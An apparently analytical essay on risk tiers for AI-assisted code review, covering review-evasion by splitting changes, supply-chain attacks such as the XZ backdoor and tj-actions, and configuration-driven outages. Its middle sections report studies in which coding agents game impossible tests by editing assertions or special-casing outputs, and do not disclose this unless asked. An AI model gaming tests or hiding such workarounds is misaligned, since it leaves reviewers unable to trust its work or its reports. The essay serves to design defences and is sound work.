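Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a working system that relies heavily on size. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sorts each change into one of three tiers, which determine how many AI agents review it. The tiers don't determine whether a person reads the change, and Cloudflare says that the system is not a replacement for human review. In the simplified code that the company published, the algorithm works like this:

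```
lines = lines added + lines removed
files = number of files in the change

1. More than 50 files, or any security-sensitive path:   full
2. Otherwise, at most 10 lines and at most 20 files:     trivial
3. Otherwise, at most 100 lines and at most 20 files:    lite
4. Anything else:                                        full
```

Security-sensitive paths include `auth/`, `crypto/` and any other path that sounds security-related. The 50-file threshold has no effect in this version, because steps 2 and 3 already exclude changes with more than 20 files. Cloudflare's summary of the tiers omits short changes with 21 to 50 files, but the code gives them a full review.

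The figures below cover March 10 to April 9, 2026, and include repeat reviews after an author revised a change.

| Tier | AI agents | Reviews | Share of reviews | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 2 | 24,529 | 19% | $0.20 |
| Lite | 4 | 27,558 | 21% | $0.67 |
| Full | 7 or more | 78,611 | 60% | $1.68 |

The month's reviews cost about $155,000, compared with about $220,000 if every review had cost as much as the average full one. That saving is useful, but the cheapest and most expensive tiers differ by only $1.48 per review, the cost of 44 seconds of a human reviewer's time at $120 an hour. Deeper AI review is therefore worthwhile even for slight risks. For example, moving the index migration from lite to full review would cost another $1.01. If the extra agents raised the chance of catching a $200,000 fault by ten percentage points, the move would pay for itself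 whenever the probability of that fault exceeded about 0.005%.

Several changes near the thresholds end up in a tier that may be wrong for them. An edited line counts twice, once as removed and once as added, so the trivial tier allows at most five edited lines.

| Change | Lines | Files | Tier | Is that right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-line edit to `money.js`, the shop's shared rounding code | 2 | 1 | Trivial | Too low |
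| Index migration | 12 | 1 | Lite | Too low |
| `src/auth/session.js` moved to `src/accounts/`, with no edits | 0 | 1 | Trivial | Too low |
| New function name in 21 files, one line in each | 42 | 21 | Full | Probably too high |
| Corrected comment in `src/auth/` | 2 | 1 | Full | Too high |

The moved file gets a trivial review because the published code checks only the new path. The cases in the last two rows waste about a dollar each. The first three matter more, because Cloudflare lists its security and performance specialists only under the full tier. Cloudflare reports findings by type of reviewer but not by tier, so we can't tell from its figures how often a trivial review missed something that a full one would have caught.

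Generated code also makes it harder to judge risk by size. Cloudflare removes lock files, which record exact dependency versions, and most generated files before the agents read a change. It keeps migrations even if a tool has marked them as generated. The simplified code doesn't show whether Cloudflare removes these files before or after counting lines. If it counts lines first, a regenerated client could get seven agents with almost nothing to read.

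### Splitting a change to stay under a limit

Suppose an agent submits 900 changed lines in 18 files, none of them on a security-sensitive path. Cloudflare's algorithm gives the change a full review, which costs $1.68 on average. If the agent instead submits nine changes of 100 lines and two files each, all nine get a lite review. The nine reviews together cost $6.03, more than three times as much, yet the security and performance specialists may not review any of the changes. Ona's limit has the same weakness, since a 2,400-line change could be split into three changes of 800 lines. The author may be splitting changes only to follow the usual advice to keep them small, not to avoid scrutiny.

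Two changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together. At the online shop, one change might add a function that cancels an order without checking who asked. Nothing uses the function yet, so the reviewer sees no way to misuse it. A week later, a ten-line change connects it to a public web address. This second change looks routine, but it lets anyone cancel anyone else's order.

There is some evidence that repeated changes are a warning sign. Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues found in *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* that bursts of changes to a Windows Vista component predicted defects better than code complexity or the amount of changed code did. Graves, Karr and colleagues found that a module's length no longer helped to predict its faults once they accounted for how often developers had changed it. Difficult code may simply need more changes, so these findings don't establish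 that splitting work into more changes causes faults. But a tool that looks at each change separately will miss a pattern of repeated changes to the same code.

Researchers have had to decide what counts as one change too. Purushothaman and Perry added up all the edits to a file under the same request, so a one-line edit didn't count as a one-line change if it belonged to a larger piece of work. A team could do this for agents by attaching a task number to every pull request and adding up the lines and files for the whole task. Each part would then get the depth of review that the total requires:

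tier of a change = max(path tier, size tier of the whole task)

An author could still get around this by opening several tasks, so the tool should also add up recent changes to the same files, perhaps over the past week. This will sometimes combine unrelated work and make the total too high. Authors could still split their work to make it easier to read, but doing so would no longer get them a lighter review.

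Like fan-out, size can raise a tier but never lower it. But the formula can't correct a path tier that is too low for a short change. The shop's policy has no rule for migrations, so the twelve-line index change would get only one human reviewer if its file were in `src/`.

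## Which files look harmless but can do great damage?

The shop's policy is also too lenient with some files that customers never see. It puts documentation in tier 1 and tests in tier 2 because neither becomes part of the running shop. This is reasonable for a corrected typo or a new test, but some files outside the running shop control how the team builds, checks or writes the software customers use.

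| Kind of file | Why it often gets a light review | What it can affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | They don't run in the live service | Whether CI stops later faults |
| Test fixtures (stored sample data) | They look like inert data, and people can't read many of them | Test results, and the program itself if the build uses them |
| Build scripts | They seem like plumbing | Everything in the finished program |
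| CI workflows | A mistake usually just breaks the build | Credentials and published releases |
| Documentation | Only people read most of it | Mostly its readers, but the folder may hold scripts that build the website |
| Agent instruction files | They are plain text, like documentation | How agents write later changes |

Workflows and build scripts often run with credentials, such as the password or token needed to publish a release. Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research team, warns that someone who tampers with a workflow can leak those credentials or alter the software that users receive. GitHub workflows are in a folder that the shop's policy doesn't mention, so they get one reviewer by default. A build script in `tests/` might get no reviewer before the merge.

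### XZ Utils: a backdoor in test data

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project harmless patches, gained its maintainer's trust and became a maintainer too. In February 2024, more than two years after the first patch, Jia Tan merged test files with a backdoor hidden inside. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded the project's compromised library, and the backdoor let the attacker run commands there without logging in.

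In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered the backdoor, reports that most of it was in two files in the test folder. The rest was in a build script that was included in the release archives but not in the repository. When someone built the library from an archive, the script added the hidden code.

The test files looked normal because a compression library has to be tested on strange and damaged files. The folder's README had long explained that many were made by hand and so had no source that was easier to read. Two weeks later, Jia Tan replaced the two files with new versions, which fixed errors that might have exposed the backdoor. The stated reason, that others could reproduce the files in future, sounded like good practice.

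A reviewer couldn't have recognised the code by looking at the files, but could have asked which test used them. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 did. A tool could check whether a test uses each new fixture.

A higher review tier might not have stopped the XZ attack. Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone else's approval, and the malicious build script was only in the release archive, never in a change that someone could review. Freund noticed the backdoor because it slowed logins from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. Arch Linux responded by building XZ from the repository instead of the release archive, so that it at least builds the code that reviewers can see.

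### tj-actions: an attack with no change to review

A path rule starts by listing the files in a change. Many teams on GitHub did this with a ready-made component called tj-actions/changed-files. In March 2025, an attacker altered it to expose secrets from the workflows that used it. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, package-publishing tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. GitHub (2025) reported in its advisory that over 23,000 repositories were affected, though some of them may have used the component without leaking anything.

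In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe an attack that put harmful code in a component's `index.js` file. The attacker used a stolen token from the project's bot account, encoded the suspicious part to make it hard to read, and made the edit look like the work of Renovate, a bot that submits routine dependency updates.

Teams that used the component referred to it in their workflows by a version label, and the attacker moved the existing labels to the malicious code. This required no pull request in the affected repositories, so the teams had nothing to review and a path rule there had nothing to classify. Lamb and colleagues warn that even organisations with two-person review could easily miss such an attack. They work for Datadog, which sells a tool for detecting malicious changes, but they are clearly right about this.

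A workflow can identify a component by its exact commit (saved version) instead of a label that can later point to a different version. Each update then arrives as a short pull request. If the team auto-merges those pull requests because they look routine, it loses much of the protection.

### Nx: a workflow that checked titles

Nx is a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects. In *S1ngularity*, an account by the company behind Nx of an attack in August 2025, Strumpflohner traces the attack to a small workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow had permission to change the repository, and it handled the title text unsafely, which let an outsider run commands. The attacker used this access to reach another workflow, which held the token for publishing Nx.

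The attacker used that token to publish malicious versions of Nx packages that searched developers' computers for sensitive data and posted it publicly. These versions were available for four hours. Nx has about six million installs a week, an average of roughly 140,000 every four hours, though many of those would have fetched older, clean versions.

Nx already required approval from a code owner for every pull request. The team's advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces, says that when someone reported the flaw, the team understood the mistake but not how it could expose secrets, because the title workflow had no secrets of its own. The danger came from the permissions it ran with and the other workflow it could start, and neither is obvious from a few lines that check a title.

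The change was also hard to undo. *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, by the security company Safety, dates the flawed workflow to the afternoon of August 21. A researcher publicly reported the problem about six hours later, and Nx tried to revert the change the next day. But Socket, another security company, explains that the workflow survived in outdated branches (parallel copies of the code), and the attacker exploited it on August 24. This mistake was therefore not as easy to correct as Camunda's exception for simple CI fixes assumes.

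Strumpflohner's main lesson is that reviewers will sometimes miss faults, so a team must limit the damage when they do. Nx stopped using stored publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release. In the earlier decision rule, these measures reduce L, the loss from a fault, even if reviewers catch no more faults than before.

### When an agent weakens a test

Tests can also lose their value without any attacker. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's tax calculation, a test fails, and the agent edits the test:

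```
before:   assert price_with_tax(10.00) == 12.00
after:    assert price_with_tax(10.00) > 0
```

An assertion is the line in a test that checks a result. The old assertion accepted only the correct price, but the new one accepts any positive price. CI passes, and it will still pass if a later change gets the tax wrong.

The damage from a weakened test therefore depends on later changes to the code. Suppose developers change the shop's pricing code 40 times a year, each change has a 1% chance of a fault costing $50,000, and the original test would catch 90% of those faults. Losing the test would then cost an expected $18,000 a year (40 × 0.01 × 0.9 × $50,000). If 2% of edits to existing tests did this much harm and a reviewer caught half of those harmful edits, reviewing each test edit would save an expected $180, compared with a cost of $20 for ten minutes of review.

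Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat when they can't pass a test honestly. They took 349 tasks based on real bug reports in open-source projects and altered the tests to contradict the written description, either by making a test expect a wrong result ("one-off") or by making the tests require two incompatible results ("conflicting"). They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed one, so any pass counted as cheating.

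GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests (over 79% of their cheats), while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. One was special-casing, in which the program checks for the test's input and returns the expected output.

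These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. The one-off tests were wrong, so a developer might reasonably have corrected them too. But the agents broke an explicit instruction, and a team needs to know when an agent has decided that a test is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Measure | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
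| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, small conflicting tasks | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting tasks from real projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, conflicting tasks from real projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, conflicting tasks from real projects | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only helped more with that model because it cheated mainly by editing them, but read-only tests can't prevent special-casing.

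Newer models may cheat in ways that a rule about test files would miss. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's 5.5 models small impossible tasks and let them edit the tests. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case written into the program, and none left an edited test behind. These rates can't show that models have improved since 2025, because the tasks were much simpler. On similar small tasks, Zhong and colleagues caught GPT-5 cheating only 2.9% of the time in the one-off version.

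Ghosh also found that, when asked, agents named the special case in their final reports for all 55 cheats, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of theirs without a request. A team could therefore ask every agent to report any test it edited or wrote special code for. This takes almost no effort, although an agent's own report shouldn't be the only check.

### Test edits in real projects

There is less evidence that agents weaken tests in everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving an agent had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests and 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing ones. Agents more often added tests, and when they modified one, they more often added an assertion.

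This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the problem. Milanese and colleagues studied only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst edits. They also counted deletions and modifications without separating justified ones, such as deleting a test for a feature that no longer exists, from unjustified ones, such as deleting a test because it fails.

Even intact tests may offer little protection. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents added in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. A test that runs a line also doesn't necessarily check its result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 80.2% of 86,156 edits to test files in agents' pull requests contained no explicit assertions or only weak ones.

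The 80.2% figure has no human comparison, so weak tests may not be a problem specific to agents. Milanese and colleagues found that agents' new tests were more likely than people's to check a result. Still, a team shouldn't give a change a lighter review just because it comes with a new test.

### Agent instruction files

Many repositories now contain a file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that coding agents read before they start work. Its instructions might cover how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. A path rule that puts every Markdown file in tier 1 would let anyone change these instructions without review.

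In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times on 60 impossible tasks under the ordinary instructions, but only once after Ghosh added a sentence telling it not to special-case tests. Deleting such a sentence from an instruction file could increase cheating, and in a list of changed files it would look like a one-line documentation edit. Ghosh put the sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives from its operator), so a sentence in a repository file could have a smaller effect.

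A bad instruction can also outlast the task that introduced it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that when agents modify the software that runs them, later versions inherit any faults they introduce, and these can accumulate. The same could happen if a team lets agents update their own instruction files. An AI reviewer should therefore take its instructions from the main code, as the shop's tool does for the review policy.

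### How Vercel and Meta treat tests

Vercel classes tests and documentation as low risk, so they can merge without a human reviewer unless one of its fixed rules applies. Its classifier labelled only 0.4% of documentation changes as high risk. Vercel doesn't specify how it treats agent instruction files or distinguish a new test from a deleted one. A team with a similar policy could use Vercel's CODEOWNERS override to protect its workflows and instruction files.

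Meta's automated changes often come from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for particular coding jobs. Adams and colleagues report that Meta requires review before a runbook's changes land if the runbook's name contains certain words, such as "test". The rule is meant to keep a person involved in changes to test infrastructure.

But the AI reviewer in the same system treats added tests and documentation updates as signs of safety, and Adams and colleagues elsewhere include "test updates" among the safe patterns. Meta is therefore more wary of runbooks with "test" in their names than of edits to tests. The name is a crude guide to risk, since a runbook called "generate missing tests" needs a human reviewer even if it only adds tests. A runbook called "fix broken checks" might rewrite assertions and avoid the filter, though it would still have to pass Meta's other eligibility checks.

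### A finer rule

A better policy would consider both the type of file and what the change does to it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies ways that agents cheat on coding tasks, provides a useful list of what to watch. It includes assertions, skipped tests, fixtures and stored copies of expected output. For the online shop, the new lines might be:

```
new test, nothing existing altered         tier 2
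existing test edited, skipped or deleted   tier 3, or the tier of the tested code if higher
fixture or expected output altered         same as an edited test
binary test data added or altered          tier 3, and CI confirms that a test uses it
prose that only people read                tier 1
scripts and settings in docs/              tier 3
agent instruction files                    tier 4
build scripts and CI workflows             tier 4
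```

These lines override the folder rules, so a workflow stays in tier 4 whatever folder it is in. Any edit to an existing test counts as possibly weakening it, because software can't reliably tell whether a new assertion is weaker than the old one. If the test covers payments, the edit needs two reviewers, just as the payment code does. Instruction files also get two reviewers, which should be manageable because most are short.

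CI can help to separate added tests from weakened ones in three steps:

1. Run the tests from the main code against the program code in the change. If an old test fails, a person decides whether the test is out of date or the new code is wrong.
2. Compare the test files before and after the change. If anything existing has changed or disappeared, use the higher tier.
3. Run the new set of tests and confirm that every old test still runs. This matters because a newly added setup file can switch off other tests.

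In the tax example, the original assertion would fail in step 1, so rewriting it wouldn't hide the problem. Some harmless changes would fail too, such as renaming a function, which can break dozens of old tests. Somebody would then have to confirm that the new tests differ only in the name. None of the steps would catch a special case in the program, so a new test is no reason to lower the tier of the code submitted with it.

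New tests also run on the team's CI machines before anyone has read them. CI should run these tests, and the scripts that build the documentation, without access to publishing credentials. When a change affects a workflow, the two reviewers should check what permissions the workflow runs with and which other workflows it can start, even if it only checks titles.

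## Why have small configuration and data changes caused major outages?

Several of the largest outages of recent years began with a small change to settings or data. CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have each explained their outages, and none attributes the change to a coding agent. Path rules and size rules both tend to treat a configuration change as minor because it can be a single setting. The shop's policy puts `config/**` in tier 2, where a change merges before any human reads it.

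### Configuration takes a faster route than code

Programmers keep settings and data outside the code so that they can change a running program without releasing a new version. New code has to go through a build and tests, and many companies then release it in stages. A new setting often skips these steps, because the program that reads it is already running.

Configuration and data changes can roll out much faster than code. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes three speeds within one Microsoft service, which directs web traffic to customers' sites. New code takes two to three weeks to reach every location. Data about known attacks goes out daily, in stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting. Customers' own settings used to reach every location in five to ten minutes, which is what customers of such services expect.

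A new setting can also make a program run some of its code for the first time. Code that runs only when a setting has a particular value can pass review, testing and a staged rollout without running once if nobody has used that value yet. Engineers call a fault in such code latent because it does no harm until something triggers it.

### Data that reached untested code

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent an update to make the software detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that the update was configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". But a kernel driver, which runs in the core of Windows, used that data, and a crash there stops the whole machine.

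CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure back five months:

1. In February, CrowdStrike released software that supported a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never looked up the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers didn't use the field either.
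3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. An automated validator passed the rule because it checked it against the definition, which listed 21 fields.
5. The software looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected machines that hadn't received it yet but didn't repair those already in reboot loops. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

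CrowdStrike lacked several checks, including a comparison of the two field counts and a test with a specific value in every field. The most important missing check was probably a staged rollout. CrowdStrike already released new code to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but none of this applied to detection rules.

Google had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. Two weeks earlier, it had added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its cloud services are within a customer's quota. Google released this code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it, according to a Google incident report quoted by Willison (2025). That change came on June 12, in a policy record with blank fields. Google's database copied the record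 around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again.

TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays Google's first account, describes the trigger as an "invalid automated quota update" and reports that the global outage lasted three hours. "Automated" doesn't mean that an AI system was involved. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had a switch ready to bypass the faulty code after about 25, according to the copy of the report that Ventrata (2025) posted. They had applied the switch everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

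The new code had no error handling for blank fields and no feature flag. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, which seems too confident. A flag would have helped only if someone had tried a record with blank fields while the new code was still switched off for most customers.

### Changes that broke a different system

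Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 began with a sensible change to database permissions that let users see details of tables they could already access (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). One of Cloudflare's systems queried the same database system to list the "features", or traits of web traffic, that its bot-detection model uses. The query didn't specify which database to use, so under the new permissions it returned duplicate features.

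The resulting file went to every machine in Cloudflare's network. It normally held about 60 features, and the software that handled customers' traffic had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed. The number of features must have more than tripled, although Prince describes the file as having doubled in size.

Cloudflare had introduced the permission change gradually, but the system rebuilt the feature file every five minutes and sent each new version everywhere. Whether the file was good or bad depended on which part of the database answered the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack. A staged rollout therefore gives little protection if the files it affects go straight to every machine.

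Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began. In its recovery plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", Cloudflare (2025) later reported that the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It was the company's worst outage since 2019.

The next outage came 17 days later. Cloudflare's engineers were raising a memory limit from 128 KB to 1 MB to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They used a gradual rollout for this change. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

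To turn it off, they used a kill switch, which tells the software to skip a particular rule. Nobody had used the switch on a rule that runs other rules before. The software skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read the rule's results, found none and returned an error. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The fault had been in the code for years, and the engineers had followed the standard procedure for the switch.

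Kill switches are still worth using. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly defends them because every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways, and engineers then need a quick way to change it. But this change wasn't urgent, because the testing tool had no effect on customer traffic, according to Cloudflare. Its engineers could have turned the tool off on a few servers first.

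### Rollouts that moved on too soon

Microsoft released customers' settings in stages, but Azure Front Door still failed worldwide on October 29, 2025. Microsoft's final review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces, attributes the outage to a particular sequence of valid customer changes. Two versions of Microsoft's software processed these changes and together produced data that the servers couldn't handle safely. The servers loaded the data without trouble but crashed about five minutes later, during a clean-up task.

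| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15:35 | A customer's change produces the faulty data |
| 15:36 | The data reaches a pre-production stage |
| 15:39 | It has reached most locations |
| 15:41 | The first crashes occur, in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks further changes |
| 15:45 | Servers are crashing at locations worldwide |

The rollout waited only about a minute at each stage, so the crashes in pre-production came two minutes after most locations had received the data. Because the rollout had appeared successful, Microsoft's system had also saved the new settings as its "last known good" copy, the version it normally restores after a failure. Engineers had to remove the faulty settings from that copy by hand. The outage lasted eight hours and 24 minutes, partly because servers needed about four and a half hours to reload their settings.

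According to the final review, the customers' changes were valid. In a preliminary account quoted by InfoQ (2025), Microsoft had blamed an "inadvertent tenant configuration change", which sounds like a mistake that a careful reader might have caught.

Azure Front Door runs in more than 200 locations so that it can survive the loss of a server, a site or a region. But those locations all load the same settings, and ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how servers across the network failed to load properly.

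A smaller outage occurred on October 9 when Microsoft's engineers, during a manual clean-up, bypassed the protection system that had blocked some faulty data. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires clean-up work to go through the same stages as any other change.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a related failure on September 30, 2026, although its trigger wasn't a configuration change in the usual sense. Microsoft had temporarily paused updates to some of the gateways that connect customers' networks to Azure. When the pause expired, many updates resumed at once, and the restarting gateways overwhelmed the system that supplied their settings. An earlier change had already slowed that system. Customers in 33 regions had intermittent problems over five hours and 45 minutes.

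A health check in Microsoft's software again passed too early. The software marked some restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings, then moved on to their backups, which left some customers without a connection. This time the last known good settings worked. The gateways loaded them after about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch new ones, then reconnected.

### How path and size rules would have classified these changes

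The table below applies the shop's path rules and Cloudflare's size thresholds to the six outages. The author reconstructed both tier columns because the operators didn't give file paths or line counts. The reconstruction treats each change as a text file in the shop's repository wherever it could have been one, and the size column leaves out Cloudflare's separate rule for security-sensitive paths.

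| Outage | Change | Scale and duration | Path tier (reconstructed) | Size tier (reconstructed) | Control that would have limited the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | Two new detection rules | Over 8 million machines; update live for 78 minutes | 2 | Trivial or lite | Staged rollout of rules |
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | Policy record with blank fields | Global; about 3 hours | 2 | Trivial | Rejecting blank fields; copying policies region by region |
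| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | Valid customer settings | Worldwide; 8 hours 24 minutes | None, as customers made the change | None | Longer waits between stages |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Database permissions | Most core traffic; about 3 hours | 4 if stored in `infra/` | Trivial or lite | Checking the file's size before sending it |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | Testing tool turned off | 28% of web traffic; 25 minutes | 2 | Trivial | Gradual rollout of the setting |
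| Azure gateways, September 30, 2026 | Pause on updates expired | 33 regions; 5 hours 45 minutes | None, as no file changed | None | Resuming updates gradually |

The shop's policy would have let three of the changes merge before anyone read them. The database permissions change would have had two reviewers only if the shop kept its permissions in `infra/`. The size rule does even worse, because it puts every change it can measure in one of its two lowest tiers.

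Even these results may overstate how well the rules would have worked. CrowdStrike's engineers create detection rules in a web-style interface, and Google's policy record went into a database. Neither change would necessarily have appeared in a pull request, so a tool that classifies pull requests might never have checked it.

### What a reviewer would have seen

Putting configuration in a higher tier helps only if reviewers can find the faults, and in most of these cases they probably couldn't have.

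A reviewer of CrowdStrike's new rule would have seen a value in the 21st field and a definition that listed 21 fields. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to open the code that supplied the inputs and count them. The reviewer would also have known that four earlier rules of the same type had worked. Cloudflare's permission change did what its author intended but broke a query in another system. Azure's customers had made valid changes that Microsoft's staff had no reason to read.

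Google's outage is the strongest argument for human review. Someone reading the policy record might have asked why some fields were blank, and someone reading the new code two weeks earlier might have asked what it would do with a blank field. Cloudflare's December outage is a less clear case. The setting looked harmless, but an engineer who knew the rule system well might have remembered that nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. Knowing where the fault was also makes it easy to overestimate what reviewers would have noticed.

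Even without finding the fault, a reviewer can ask how quickly a change will spread and how the team will stop it if something goes wrong. In December, a reviewer who asked would have learned that the change would reach every server within seconds, which was a good reason to use the slower system for a tool that no customer needed.

### What validation, input limits and staged rollout add

Validation works best when it uses the program that will read the data. CrowdStrike's validator compared each rule with a written definition, so it repeated the definition's mistake. A test that loaded the new rule into the real software and triggered it would have crashed a test machine instead of customers' machines. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, and its root cause analysis recommends testing inside the component that reads the rules.

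Microsoft has taken this idea further with a process called Food Taster. Each server runs a second copy of the software, which handles no customer traffic and loads new settings first. The main copy loads them only if the second copy succeeds. In December 2025, Microsoft expected the process to be running worldwide by January 2026. It should catch settings that crash the software, but not settings that load properly and do the wrong thing, such as blocking legitimate customers.

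Input limits need more care than they might seem to. Cloudflare already had a limit of 200 features, and the software crashed because it had no safe response when a file exceeded it. Two additions would have helped:

- The system that builds the file could refuse to send one with more than 200 features, or one that had grown by, say, half since the last version.
- Each server could keep using its previous file if it can't load the new one.

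Cloudflare's plan after the December outage includes the second measure, or letting traffic through without a bot score. Letting traffic through is reasonable for bot detection, but at the online shop, a login check that lets everyone through when its settings are damaged would be much worse than an outage. Even in bot detection, a failure without a crash can do harm. On November 18, Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have blocked many real visitors.

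Staged rollout protects against faults that nobody anticipated, provided that

w > d

where w is the wait at each stage and d is the time a fault takes to appear. In October 2025, Azure's w was about one minute and its d about five. Microsoft has since changed both. It lengthened the whole rollout to about 45 minutes, and it made servers finish processing new settings before reporting success, so that this type of fault should appear within ten seconds. Reducing d is the better fix where it's possible, because it doesn't delay every other change. A team should also wait for at least d before saving new settings as its last known good copy.

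A rough calculation shows that staging can save much more than review. Suppose a setting has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would cost $10 million if it reached every machine, so the expected loss is $10,000. A reviewer who catches 10% of such faults saves $1,000. A first stage on 1% of machines that reveals 90% of the faults saves about $8,900. If the team does both, review saves only about another $109, so it is still just worthwhile if half an hour of review costs $60.

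The main drawback of staging is delay, which matters when the data is meant to stop an attack. Prince argues that Cloudflare has to update its bot-detection file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. But Microsoft waits more than 12 hours when sending out its own attack data, so the need for speed may vary more than operators assume. CrowdStrike's update was routine and gathered information on *possible* new techniques, so sending it to only 1% of machines for the first hour would probably have done little harm.

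### How often configuration triggers outages

These cases can't show how common such failures are, because they are well known for their size. A list of famous outages leaves out the many configuration changes that did no harm and the smaller outages that nobody wrote about.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's internal outage reports, though the data is old (2010 to 2017). New code releases, which Google calls binary pushes, triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration pushes triggered 31%. The next most common trigger, a change in user behavior, accounted for only 9%, and hardware for 2%.

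Configuration changes triggered nearly as many outages at Google as new code did, but the risk of each change also depends on how many of each kind Google made. If it pushed configuration ten times as often as code, each configuration push was about one-twelfth as likely to cause an outage. Every outage also counts equally in these shares, so we can't tell from them whether configuration caused the worst ones.

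The split between code and configuration is also less clear than it looks in these figures. Google's 2025 outage would presumably count as a configuration push, because a policy record triggered it, but the faulty code had arrived two weeks earlier. CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's outages also combined new data with an old fault in the code. Some of the 31% may therefore have been code faults that testing with more unusual data would have found.

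Recent large outages have had other causes too. Google Cloud (2026) traces an outage of over two hours in August 2026 to maintenance on fibre-optic cables. In a separate report, Google Cloud (2026) attributes an interruption of nearly 15 hours in July to a power fault and a cooling failure. Microsoft reports that on September 29, 2026, a routine release of an internal service cleared its stored data at a busy time and disrupted AI services in Sweden for almost six hours.

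All three of these incidents stayed within one region or a smaller area, whereas the configuration outages spread across many regions or the whole world. Three incidents are far too few to establish a pattern, and the configuration outages were included because they were large. But a plausible reason for the difference is that a power cut affects the machines in one building, while a bad setting affects every machine that loads it.

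### A better rule for the shop's configuration

The evidence supports a fairly modest change to the shop's policy. Configuration isn't always dangerous, and many settings affect almost nobody. But the policy was wrong to assume that a short edit does limited damage and that a revert undoes it. A better rule would depend on how a setting reaches the live service:

```
settings used only in tests or staging       tier 2
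live settings that go out in stages          tier 3
live settings that reach every machine fast  tier 4
code that generates a settings file          same tier as that file
```

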